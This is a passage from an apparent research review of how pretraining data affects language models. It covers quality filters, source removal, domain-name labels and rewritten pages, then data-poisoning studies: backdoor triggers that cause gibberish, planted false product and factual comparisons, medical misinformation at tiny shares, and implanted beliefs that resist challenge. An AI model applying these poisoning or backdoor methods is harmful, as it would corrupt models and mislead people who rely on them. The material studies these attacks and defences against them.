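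| Text kept | All questions | Biomedical questions | Questions about books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring 91% | +2.5% | +6.1% | −2.2% |
| Best-scoring 84% | +1.0% | +3.7% | −4.0% |
| Best-scoring 73% | +1.2% | +1.8% | −3.5% |
| Best-scoring 46% | +0.7% | +1.7% | −6.7% |
| Worst-scoring 73% | −3.1% | −2.2% | +2.1% |

Removing the worst tenth of the corpus improved the model's performance even though it had less text to train on. Removing more helped less, and removing the best quarter hurt performance. Filtering also improved answers to biomedical questions, although the classifier gives biomedical text low quality scores. Longpre and colleagues conclude that one measure of quality can't predict how a filter will affect different subjects.

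FineWeb-Edu relies on a language model's ratings of educational value instead of a reference collection. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5, and a filter trained on these ratings then scored the pages in FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. Keeping pages that scored at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the corpus. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a later effort to select from the same pages, reports that a threshold of 2 would have left 5.4 trillion.

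To test the filter, the researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens from each version. With the filter, accuracy rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and the first gain is larger than it looks. But the filter and the tests have much in common. The researchers told Llama to concentrate on primary and middle school knowledge, to avoid favouring very technical pages such as abstracts of scientific papers, and ARC consists of school science questions. The gain shows that the filter finds text that teaches school science, but it may be weak evidence about subjects on which web authors disagree.

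Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, made filters easier to compare by fixing the model's architecture, the training recipe and 53 tests, so that only the data varied. Their pool contains 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. In models with seven billion parameters, MMLU accuracy ranged from 35% to 44% depending only on the details of the filter. The best classifier they tried was one of the simplest, which looks only at single words and pairs of words. They also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in identifying training data that raises test scores.

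That classifier, the DCLM-fasttext filter from the corpus audits, depends heavily on its positive examples. *SmolLM2* (2025) lists them as a set of instructions with model-written answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Readers of that forum vote for explanations they like, so a clearly explained myth can be popular too. *SmolLM2* also reports that models trained on FineWeb-Edu do better on MMLU, ARC and another science test, while models trained on the DCLM corpus do better on two tests of common sense. Its developers settled on a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM, which kept most of both advantages.

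*QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) separates several meanings of quality that these filters combine. A language model compares pairs of texts and chooses the one that requires more expertise to understand, contains more facts, is better written, or has more educational value. A smaller model then learns a score s for each text from these choices:

$$P(A\text{ chosen over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

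Rating a page for expertise and facts doesn't involve checking its claims. A page that wrongly claims, in anatomical detail, that cracking knuckles wears away cartilage would still require expertise and appear full of facts. Among the models that Wettig and colleagues trained, those trained on text chosen for educational value did best on ordinary benchmarks. As with the other filters, the evidence covers how much the models knew and could do, not how often they repeated misconceptions.

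### What heavy filtering removes

A strict filter may remove more of specialists' writing than of most other authors'. Longpre and colleagues found that PubMed articles and academic papers scored low on predicted quality, and they warn that a filter with too narrow a reference collection could remove useful specialised text. FineWeb-Edu's filter favours school-level explanations, which could have the same effect. It might keep a science teacher's page on joints but remove a rheumatologist's trial report, even though the teacher probably relies on such research.

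Heavy filtering also reduces coverage. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that the model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, but worse at predicting general web pages, Reddit, Twitter and the anonymous forum 4chan. The filtering reduced the share of the corpus about business, finance, law, entertainment and travel.

Some of this loss may be welcome, because training on fewer forum posts probably exposes a model to fewer myths. But a model also has to recognise a myth when a user repeats one, and it may learn to do so from bad text, as Ravfogel and colleagues' small networks did.

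A similar effect occurs with toxic language in real corpora. Longpre and colleagues removed the text that a classifier rated as most toxic, and their models wrote less toxic text but were also worse at identifying it. The models that identified it best were trained on a corpus with the least toxic pages removed. Filtering out toxic text also hurt question answering. When the filter removed 39% of C4, the average score fell by 2.7%, though some of that drop may be due to having less text.

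Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue for keeping toxic text in pretraining data and suppressing toxicity later. They pretrained models on different mixtures of C4 and 4chan posts. The models trained on more 4chan text represented toxicity more distinctly in their activations, which made it easier to suppress afterwards by adjusting those activations. This gave a better trade-off between toxicity and general ability than the cleaner corpus did.

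The argument might extend to falsehoods, because a model with a clear representation of conspiracy theorists could be easier to steer away from them. But toxic text is usually recognizable from its wording, whereas a false claim about knuckles can look exactly like a true one. A developer who keeps false text also needs the later correction to work on every topic, which isn't a concern for pages that have been removed. Neither experiment tested factual accuracy in this way, so the case against heavy filtering is stronger for coverage than for truthfulness.

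### Removing whole sources

Filters evaluate each page separately. To measure what each kind of source contributes, Longpre and colleagues removed one kind at a time from The Pile, retrained the model without it, and tested the model on 27 sets of questions.

| Source removed | Text remaining | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 73% | −4.8% |
| Books | 93% | −2.7% |
| Pages popular on Reddit | 93% | −1.4% |
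| PubMed | 85% | −1.2% |
| Legal text | 91% | −0.6% |
| Wikipedia | 98% | −0.3% |
| Code and mathematics | 81% | −0.1% |
| Academic papers | 87% | +0.2% |
| Social media and conversations | 99% | +0.4% |

General web text and books mattered most. Removing Common Crawl lowered scores on academic questions by 5.9%, while removing the academic papers raised them by 2.2%. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the web and books already cover much of the knowledge the academic questions require. But PubMed was hard to replace, since removing it lowered biomedical scores by 5.8%.

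Wikipedia may contribute more than the small effect of removing it suggests, because it made up only about 2% of the corpus and other pages repeat much of its content. The smaller differences are also unreliable. Removing social media, about 1% of the text, lowered scores on questions about web pages by 3.7%, and every other removal lowered them by at least 2.5%. The model trained on everything may have happened to do unusually well on those questions.

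These tests also can't show whether a source made the model more accurate where sources conflict. If Wikipedia helped mainly by outweighing a few dozen myths found in other sources, removing it might hardly change the average score over thousands of ordinary questions.

In a related comparison, Li and colleagues found in *DataComp-LM* that RefinedWeb, which consists only of filtered web pages, produced better models than RedPajama and the first version of Dolma, which both add sources such as Wikipedia. The added sources may still be useful, because RefinedWeb also uses a better method to extract text from web pages, which could account for part of the gap.

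Removing repeated pages can make training data worse. FineWeb's developers first removed near-duplicates across all their crawls. In one crawl from 2013, this left only 10% of the text, and models learned less from that 10% than from the 90% that had been removed. The remaining pages contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. Good pages probably stay online for years and reappear in later crawls, so removing duplicates across crawls discards them and keeps junk that appeared only once. The developers switched to removing duplicates only within each crawl.

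The date of a source also matters. Longpre and colleagues built versions of C4 from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022 and tested models on news, Twitter and science tasks from different years. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 0.4 points lower on average for each year between the corpus and the test, even after fine-tuning on examples from the right period. A model pretrained on text up to 2022 did worse on tasks from the Obama years than models pretrained on older text. When a fact has changed, adding recent pages can therefore make a model less likely to give the older version, which may be the right answer to a question about the past.

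### When a small source leaves no trace

A source's influence can depend on whether its share of the text passes a threshold, rather than growing steadily with that share. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text. Below a certain share of the mixture, the model memorised almost none of the biographies, even with long training. Above it, the number it memorised rose quickly. Larger models had lower thresholds.

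Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A model that can't store everything should spend its capacity where this lowers the average loss most. A made-up example shows why the result can be so abrupt. Suppose a model has some spare capacity. If it uses it to store the biographies, its loss on each token of biography falls by 1 nat (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). If it uses it to predict web text a little better, its loss on each web token falls by 0.01. When biographies are a share r of the text, storing them pays if

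$$r\times 1>(1-r)\times 0.01$$

which is true when r is above about 1%. At 0.5%, the better choice is to store none of them, and at 2% it is to store as many as will fit. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so spare capacity gains it less there. If the gain falls to 0.002, the threshold drops to about 0.2%.

This matters for experts because they often write a small share of the text about their subject. Under the mixture formula from the theory section, a source that makes up 0.3% of the text has 0.3% of the influence. If the model's capacity is limited, the source may have no influence. But the biographies were unrelated to the web text around them, while a rheumatologist's claims overlap with what many other people write. An expert source may therefore be easier to learn than this experiment suggests.

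Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) studied a similar problem in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, which measures how much knowledge a model of a given size can store. They also used invented biographies, and found that mixing in junk text sharply reduced how many facts the model retained from the useful text. The junk took up capacity and training time but contained nothing the tests covered. Adding a special token to the start of each useful document recovered much of the lost knowledge. They suggest that adding domain names such as wikipedia.org to real documents would work the same way, since a model could learn which domains are rich in knowledge and prioritize them.

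*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) points out that that experiment had only two artificial kinds of data and no real web addresses. The experiment also shows the model favouring text that is worth memorising, which is not always text that is true. A site full of detailed, consistent but false biographies would presumably have benefited from the token just as much.

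### Labelling pages with their web address

Gao and colleagues tested the idea on real web text, under the name MeCo. For the first 90% of training, each document begins with its domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org. The model uses this label u to predict the document x, but training doesn't ask it to predict the label itself:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t \log \hat p(x_t\mid u, x_{<t})$$

where x_{<t} is the document up to token t. The final 10% of training uses ordinary documents with no label, so that the model also works without one. This step is necessary, because a model that had labels throughout averaged only 50.3 on ten tests when the researchers tested it without them, against 55.7 for ordinary training.

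The main results are for models with 1.6 billion parameters trained on the DCLM corpus. "Stricter filter" means the researchers kept only the top-scoring 70% of a sample of documents.

| Training | Tokens | Average of ten tests | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 160 billion | 55.7 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| Ordinary, stricter filter | 160 billion | 56.0 | 37.2 | 37.8 |
| Ordinary | 240 billion | 56.7 | 37.1 | 37.8 |
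| With domain names | 160 billion | 56.7 | 36.3 | 38.5 |

The model trained with domain names matched the average score of one trained on 50% more text, which is the basis for the claim that domain names reduce the text needed by 33%. The underlying difference in average score is one point, but models improve slowly at this stage, so even a small gain corresponds to a great deal of text. Scores rose five points on a test of elementary science facts, barely rose on MMLU, and fell slightly on three of the ten tests.

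The last column gives rare evidence on whether changing a pretraining corpus affects how often a model repeats falsehoods. The TruthfulQA score rose by 3.3 points with domain names, but this could easily be chance. Each score comes from a single model and at most 817 questions, and if we treat the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points. More ordinary training and stricter filtering also each raised the score by 2.6 points, so these results don't show that knowing the source makes a model more truthful than other improvements of the same size do.

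Gao and colleagues also replaced each domain name with a random string, so every Wikipedia page began with the same string. The average was again 56.7. Short topic descriptions written by a language model did almost as well, while domain endings such as "org" did worse. The label's meaning therefore seems unimportant, as long as the labels group documents finely enough. The model may be learning which sources to trust, since the fine-tuning experiments showed that models can learn to associate a random tag with how reliable its text is. But the results fit equally well with a model that learns only which documents belong together, and Gao and colleagues leave both explanations open.

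A more direct test put a web address in front of each question. With the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, the model answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly, compared with 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan. The gap of 7.3 points between the two sites suggests that the model associates some sites with better answers than others. Most of the gap came from the gain with Fact Monster's address, though, and a quiz site's address may simply signal that a short factual answer follows. The test also included no questions about popular myths, on which the two sites might disagree.

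### Which labels help

Other researchers have had mixed results. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. A model trained with full web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match the final score of ordinary training, but only when five worked examples preceded each test question. Without the examples, the average scores were 46.9 for training with addresses and 46.7 for ordinary training. They also tried removing the labels for the last tenth of training, as Gao and colleagues had done, and found no benefit, perhaps because their data and tests differed from Gao's.

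In the first study, labels for quality, topic and format gave no clear benefit. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that these labels help if they are detailed enough. The fine quality labels in the table have one more digit than the coarse ones, which are whole numbers.

| Label before each document | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
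| Fine quality score | 47.3 |
| Coarse quality score | 46.6 |
| Topic and format, in a model's own words | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, from a fixed list | 46.7 |
| Five tokens with no meaning | 47.1 |

The differences are again small, and combining web addresses with quality scores gave no lasting extra benefit. The weak results for coarse scores are limited evidence against labelling reliability, because FineWeb-Edu had already discarded every page rated below 3. With only pages rated 3, 4 or 5 left, the experiment compared good pages with slightly better ones and did not test whether a model learns to discount pages labelled as low quality.

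Fan and colleagues also examined why web addresses speed up training. The last part of an address often summarises the page, for example by naming an article's subject, so the model can copy words from it. This makes the training loss fall faster without the model necessarily learning more. Probes also gave evidence of a deeper effect, because models trained with addresses carried more information about a document's educational quality and about which of 13 *Guardian* journalists had written an article. A model would need both kinds of information to tell authors apart, but neither a page's educational quality nor a journalist's style shows whether the text is correct.

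### When labels make inference worse

A label could also stop a model from learning to recognise a source without one. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) studied this with artificial languages. A program generated each sentence by making five choices, each between two sets of rules, which gave 32 possible grammars. Some models saw labels for these choices on half of their training sentences, and others never saw any. At test time, every model had to complete a sentence correctly without labels.

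| Labels in training | Correct after 5 tokens | Correct after 10 | Correct after 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% |
| Three of the five choices | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| All five choices | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% |

Given only five tokens, models trained with three or five labels almost always failed, while the model trained without labels usually succeeded. The models trained with labels failed because, as probes show, their activations after a short opening contained almost no information about which grammar was in use. Given 25 tokens, these models could identify the grammar and did as well as the others or slightly better. Average prediction loss, measured without labels, was about the same for all the models, so a developer who looked only at the loss would have missed the problem.

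Fan and colleagues' first study fits this pattern, because web addresses helped there only when the prompt was longer. People usually ask the knuckle question in one short sentence, which gives a model few clues. A model trained with labels might be good at continuing a medical review correctly but no better, or even worse, at deciding which kind of author to imitate when it answers such a short question. This is a guess based on artificial grammars, which have no true or false sentences, and the collapse was much less severe with real web text.

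These studies measured efficiency and general knowledge, except for a single column of TruthfulQA scores in Gao and colleagues' paper. None pretrained a model on conflicting claims from a reliable and an unreliable site and then tested which claim it believed when the prompt had no label. Such a test is feasible because Common Crawl keeps the web address of every page. For now, the best evidence that models learn which sources to trust comes from fine-tuning.

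### Web pages rewritten by models

Filtering throws away most of the web, so some developers have language models rewrite pages into a more useful form. In the influential *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024), a model paraphrased pages from C4 in several styles, including Wikipedia's. Training on the original and rewritten pages together was about three times faster than training on the originals alone. The usual evidence for rewriting, as for filters and labels, is better prediction and higher scores on general tests.

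Rewriting is a problem for a model that judges sources by their style. In the earlier example, experts were right in 90% of their documents and laypeople in 27.5%. A clinical style appeared in 18 of the 20 expert documents and 8 of the 80 lay ones, so about 71% of the documents in that style were right. Now suppose that a language model picks half of the remaining documents at random and rewrites them in a clinical style without changing their claims. The style then appears in 19 expert documents and 44 lay ones, and the share that is right falls to

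$$\frac{19\times 0.9+44\times 0.275}{63}=\frac{29.2}{63}\approx 46\%$$

The corpus contains exactly the same claims as before, but a greedy model that continues a clinical text now repeats the myth. A quality filter run after the rewriting would also score these pages higher. This example assumes that the rewriting model leaves claims unchanged. In practice, it might correct the myth, which would help, or introduce errors of its own. If one model rewrites millions of pages, those errors are likely to be coherent.

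Keeping the original web address with each rewritten page would preserve some of the lost information. A label such as en.wikipedia.org would identify where the claims came from, even though a model chose the words. But the address can't show whether the rewriting changed a claim, so a developer who wants to check also needs to keep the original page.

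## Falsehoods planted in training data

Some researchers write false text themselves, add a known amount of it to the training data, and measure how the model changes. They know the added claims are false, whereas researchers who test filters, mixtures and labels rarely know which claims in their data are false. Most of those who plant false text want to understand data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, but their experiments also help show how much false text it takes to change what a model believes.

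### False comparisons in pretraining

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model learned from 100 billion tokens of the Dolma corpus, and text they had planted made up 0.1% of the total. To see whether the effects would last, they then fine-tuned the models into chatbots, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

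In three of the four experiments, the planted text taught the model to misbehave whenever a prompt contained a certain string of characters, called a trigger. The fourth targeted the model's beliefs and used no trigger, so the planted text could affect the answers given to anyone who asked about the subject.

For the belief experiment, the researchers chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons. The planted text always favoured one product in each pair and gave the wrong answer to each factual comparison, for example that California is larger than Texas or that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions about each pair. The researchers put 40 of these into the training data as short dialogues and kept 10 for testing. They counted a test as a success for the planted belief if the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the opposite one.

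The effect survived both rounds of fine-tuning. For both products and facts, models trained on the planted dialogues consistently favoured the planted answers more often than models trained without them. Zhang and colleagues plot the increase on charts that end at 25 percentage points, so it was moderate. The largest possible increase for products was about 50 points, because the researchers picked the favoured brand at random and an ordinary model should already prefer it about half the time. Larger models were not clearly more or less susceptible.

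The experiments with triggers had more extreme results. One trigger made models produce gibberish in response to up to 100% of prompts, even after fine-tuning, and it still worked when the planted text was only 0.001% of the corpus. A second trigger made models repeat their prompts, and this effect also survived fine-tuning. A third, meant to make them comply with harmful requests, did not work. The 0.001% figure applies only to gibberish, since the team did not test beliefs at any share below 0.1%.

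The belief test was also fairly narrow. Its questions reworded comparisons that the models had seen in question-and-answer form, so the results can't show whether a model would plan a drive across Texas as if the state were smaller than California. The models had received only about 5% of the training that Dolma's developers gave their own models, and the largest averaged 51% on eight general tests, against 63% for the fully trained version. A model that had learned more geography might have been harder to mislead.

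### Medical misinformation

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) tested a share of false claims a hundred times smaller, with medical misinformation making up 0.001% of the training tokens, or one in every 100,000. Harmful completions rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that summarises the study.

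The benchmarks missed the problem, which isn't surprising because they average over many topics. Suppose a test covers 1,000 topics equally and a model has learned falsehoods about ten of them. Even if the model gets every question on those ten wrong, its score falls by at most one percentage point, which is easy to mistake for chance.

Alber and colleagues therefore propose checking what a model writes instead of relying on its test scores. Their program compares the medical relationships in an answer, such as which drug treats which disease, with those stored in a biomedical knowledge graph. The review reports that it caught 91.9% of harmful passages and had an F1 score of 85.7%. Together these figures imply a precision of about 80%, meaning that roughly one warning in five was a false alarm. (The review itself gives 81.3%, which doesn't quite fit the other two numbers.)

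In everyday use, a larger share of warnings would probably be false alarms, because precision falls when harmful passages are rarer. If half of the test passages were harmful, these figures imply that the program wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At the same error rates, if only 5% of a chatbot's answers were harmful, about four in five warnings would be false alarms.

The check has the advantage of not depending on what the model believes or where a falsehood came from. But someone has to decide in advance which relationships are true, and the program can't verify a claim that the graph doesn't cover. The check presumably works better for established treatments than for new or disputed ones.

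### How a tiny share can matter

Planted text can influence a model even when it is only 0.001% of the corpus, because it may be a large share of the text on the one narrow claim it makes. A small medical site can likewise supply most of a corpus's text about a rare disease. So these results can fit the idea that a model reproduces the frequencies in its corpus, although they seem to contradict it.

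Let t be the amount of text that makes the true claim, f the amount that already makes the false one, and m the amount that someone plants. If nothing in the style separates the three, a model that matches frequencies gives the false claim a probability of

$$P(\text{false})=\frac{f+m}{t+f+m}$$

The size of the whole corpus doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose that someone plants a million tokens in a corpus of 100 billion, which is a share of 0.001%:

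| Subject of the claim | True text (tokens) | False text already there (tokens) | False share before | False share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely used drug | 200,000 | 0 | 0% | 83% |
| Common disease | 50 million | 0 | 0% | 2% |
| Knuckle-cracking | 400,000 | 600,000 | 60% | 80% |

These amounts are invented, but the amount of text about real medical subjects also varies widely. Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in The Pile, the open corpus described earlier, and found that terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, while the names of specific medications were among the rarest. Such a count overstates how much text competes with a planted claim, since many pages mention a drug without addressing the claim.

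This also explains why the gibberish trigger worked at such a small share of the training data. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so the model had no other examples from which to learn a different response. For a claim about Texas and California, the corpus is likely to contain at least some text that conflicts with it.

In the belief experiment, however, the false answers probably faced little competition from true ones. A share of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, or about a million for each of the 100 pairs if they were divided equally. With only 40 dialogues per pair, the researchers presumably repeated each one many times. The rest of the corpus is unlikely to contain a million tokens comparing the areas of Texas and California, so a large majority of the text on that exact question probably gave the false answer. It is therefore surprising that the effect was only moderate.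 One reason may be that pages giving the area of each state also support the true answer, even if they never compare the two. Another may be that the models later learned to chat from different examples. The amount of text on the narrow claim is a much better guide to the effect than the planted text's share of the corpus, though other factors also matter.

Findings on planted falsehoods also appear to conflict with Gu and colleagues' finding that a model of limited capacity may learn nothing from a small source. Their source contained many separate facts about invented people, each of which took up space in the model, whereas planted text repeats a few claims thousands of times. Repeating a claim adds little to the space needed to store it, but storing it lowers the loss every time it appears, so the claim can be worth storing even when it makes up a tiny share of the corpus.

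### Varying the ratio of false to true text

The most direct test of this account would hold the planted text fixed and vary the amount of true text on the same claim. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) came close in *Layer of Truth* by varying the ratio of planted to true text. They studied continual pretraining, in which developers update an existing model by training it further on new text.

The researchers took well-known facts, mostly from a list that psychologists use to test general knowledge, and gave each a plausible false answer. In the false version, the striped animal related to the horse is an okapi and the capital of France is Marseille. They wrote passages about each fact in the styles of social media, forums, news, encyclopedias and academic writing. They then continued training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on passages about 52 of the facts.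 False passages made up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the text.

The paper's 2026 revision reports far fewer false answers than the first version:

| False share of the new text | False answers, first version | False answers, 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% to 28% | 5% to 9% |
| 50% | over 60% for most models | 27% to 33% |
| 90% to 100% | 79% to 91% | over 55% |

The revision changes the conclusion as well as the numbers, because false text now has less influence than its share of the passages, where in the first version it had more. A simple calculation suggests that the revised figures are plausible. The models had already learned the true answers in their original pretraining. Suppose this counts as extra true text, two thirds the size of the new corpus. Frequency matching then predicts 6% false answers when a tenth of the new text is false, 30% when half is, 54% when nine tenths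 is, and 60% when all of it is.

This account is rough, since two thirds is just a value that fits the results. Individual facts also differed, with the answers to mostly the same questions flipping in each run. A figure of 30% may therefore mean that a few beliefs changed completely, rather than that every belief weakened by the same amount.

These results show no sharp threshold, and false answers became a majority only when false passages far outnumbered true ones. The 10% in this experiment is a share of text about the same 52 facts, so it isn't comparable with the 0.1% in the pretraining experiment. Larger models weren't consistently more resistant. In the first version, the 3-billion-parameter model resisted best, and the largest model gave the most false answers at the highest ratios.

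One finding doesn't fit the frequency account. The web must contain a lot of text about cheetahs, yet the answer to which animal runs fastest was among the easiest to flip. The year of a global influenza epidemic was among the hardest. Churina and colleagues suggest that models readily attach new answers to concrete, familiar facts. But each question had only one false answer, so some of those answers may have been easier to learn than others.

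Some of the changed answers may not reflect a change in belief. One planted falsehood was that hockey players hit a "ball" instead of a "puck". Answers to fill-in-the-blank prompts flipped with only 10% false text, but answers to the plain question flipped only at 100%. The researchers counted one answer as a flip even though it described a small, hard disc of vulcanised rubber, which is a puck. In another counted flip, the model wrote only that it was time to celebrate. The training had evidently damaged the models' ability to follow instructions.

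The researchers' own control experiment casts doubt on their claim that the false text caused a wider loss of ability. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a test of common sense fell by an average of 12 to 16 percentage points, depending on the ratio. When they trained the same model only on text without falsehoods, its accuracy had fallen by 15 to 17 points late in training. Average TruthfulQA scores stayed within 1.3 points of their starting values even when all of the new text was false, so this benchmark also failed to detect the planted beliefs.

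Whether clean data can reverse the change remains unknown. A workshop abstract for *Layer of Truth* lists reversibility with clean data among its measures but gives no result. The researchers compared the model's preferences at successive layers, the stages of computation between its input and its output. When at least half of the text was false, the preference for the false answer appeared mainly in the last third of the layers. Replacing some activations while the model was answering could move its preference back towards the truth. This suggests that training had not erased the original facts, but a temporary change to activations can't show what further training would do.

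### How far an implanted belief spreads

A model may repeat a false claim when asked about it directly but still reason as if the claim were false. Slocum and colleagues tested for this after fine-tuning models on synthetic documents. In the main experiments, they trained Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta, on 40,000 documents supporting one false claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They did this for each of 24 claims, which ranged from plausible news to obvious scientific errors.

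One planted claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the belief affected related tasks, the researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. These tasks don't mention the claim, but hotter ovens should affect all three. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers discarded unclear responses. Fine-tuned models usually acted on the planted claim in practical tasks, unless it was obviously wrong. A false law of gravity even changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

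The beliefs also held up well when challenged. Telling the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer according to what it really believed reduced belief only slightly. When Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim for four turns, the fine-tuned model often argued back with details from its training documents. Longer reasoning also made little difference. A Qwen model considered both baking temperatures, acknowledged that 350°F is the usual advice, and still chose 450°F.

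Stating the claim in the prompt was much less effective. Prompted models used the claim in related tasks but often abandoned it under pressure.

Some implanted beliefs were inconsistent. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. The model only partly believed the claim by the operational definition.

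The probe results were more complicated. An ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge, classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. The researchers then used a stricter method on a smaller Llama model, in which they had implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones. They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, including the implanted claims, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training.

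| Kind of false claim | Example | Claims the stricter probes identified as false |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | none |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | two of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | all |
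| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | all |

The order fits the frequency account, because the model had seen no earlier text contradicting the first kind of claim and a great deal contradicting the last. It also suggests that a claim's connections to other facts matter, since changing the law of gravity conflicts with much of physics, while a golfer's decision affects little else. But a successful probe does not prove that the model disbelieves a claim. Slocum and colleagues found that their synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probes may have detected those words instead.

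These beliefs had advantages that few claims on the web have. The documents for each claim came from a detailed description of a world in which it was true, with supporting evidence and consequences worked out. When the researchers trained only on paraphrases of that description, the beliefs spread less well. The fine-tuning also came at the end of training, and half of its text was about a single claim. Forty thousand documents here are therefore not equivalent to the same number scattered through a pretraining corpus.

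### Planted falsehoods and ordinary mistakes

Planted falsehoods, like the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, are coherent errors. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about misremembered dates and arithmetic slips, which tend to scatter.

Planted falsehoods also differ from popular myths in ways that probably make them more effective per word. People who repeat a myth often share other false beliefs and a style of writing, which a model can use to recognise them. Churina and colleagues wrote their false passages in the same five styles as their true ones, so a model could not use style to tell them apart. Popular myths also attract corrections, such as the many web pages explaining why knuckle-cracking doesn't cause arthritis. Nobody has written a rebuttal to a false claim that a researcher has just invented.

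In other respects, planted claims are at a disadvantage compared with ordinary falsehoods. Many contradict facts that nearly every other source gets right, whereas a popular myth may already be the majority view on its subject. Churina and colleagues also rejected false answers that people could too easily confuse with the truth, and ordinary mistakes are often of that kind.

The closest real-world equivalents to these planted falsehoods are probably coordinated campaigns, such as state propaganda, and chatbot errors that spread across many websites. Both can produce large amounts of text that agrees on a false claim and looks like ordinary writing. They probably influence models most on subjects that few other people have written about.

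## What finished models show: sources they trust and errors they repeat

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model to find out how a propaganda campaign affected it, so they test the finished product. Some researchers put conflicting sources in a prompt and record which one the model follows. Others search a model's answers for traces of its training data.

### Institutions, individuals and repetition

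Schuster, Gautam and Markert (*Whose Facts Win?*, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models released between July 2024 and March 2025. They gave each model two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two versions. They then repeated the question with a source named above each table. The sources were also invented, so a real newspaper's politics or record could not affect the choice. One source might be the civil registry of a fictional town and the other a social media user with a random name.

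Their measure is how far the sources move the model's answer:

$$SP=P(A\mid\text{tables with sources})-P(A\mid\text{tables alone})$$

P(A) is the probability the model gives to the version in table A. If P(A) is 50% without sources and 60% when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports B, the preference for the government agency is 10 percentage points. The researchers averaged over both orders of the tables, because models also tend to favour one position.

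All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one without. When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 ranked government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

Repetition overturned this ranking. The researchers set one government table against a claim from social media and varied how often the social media claim appeared:

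| Social media side of the conflict | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with an identical table | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points |

In the first two cases, every model switched to the social media version. In the third, where two people made the claim but the text appeared only once, the models kept preferring the government version. Their preferences therefore depended mainly on repeated text and hardly at all on how many people made the claim. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, naming the sources favored the government over social media by only 3.4 points, while repetition shifted the preference by 33.2 points.

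Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to answer the same way with and without a repeated table. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the shift from 33.2 points to 7.2, even though the training used different kinds of source from the test.

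These conflicts are unusual because only the source favours either side. Most models still usually picked a version when the researchers offered "Can't be answered" as an option, though a careful reader might have declined to answer. The test deliberately leaves out sources with expertise in the subject and claims of unequal plausibility, both of which occur in real conflicts.

### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

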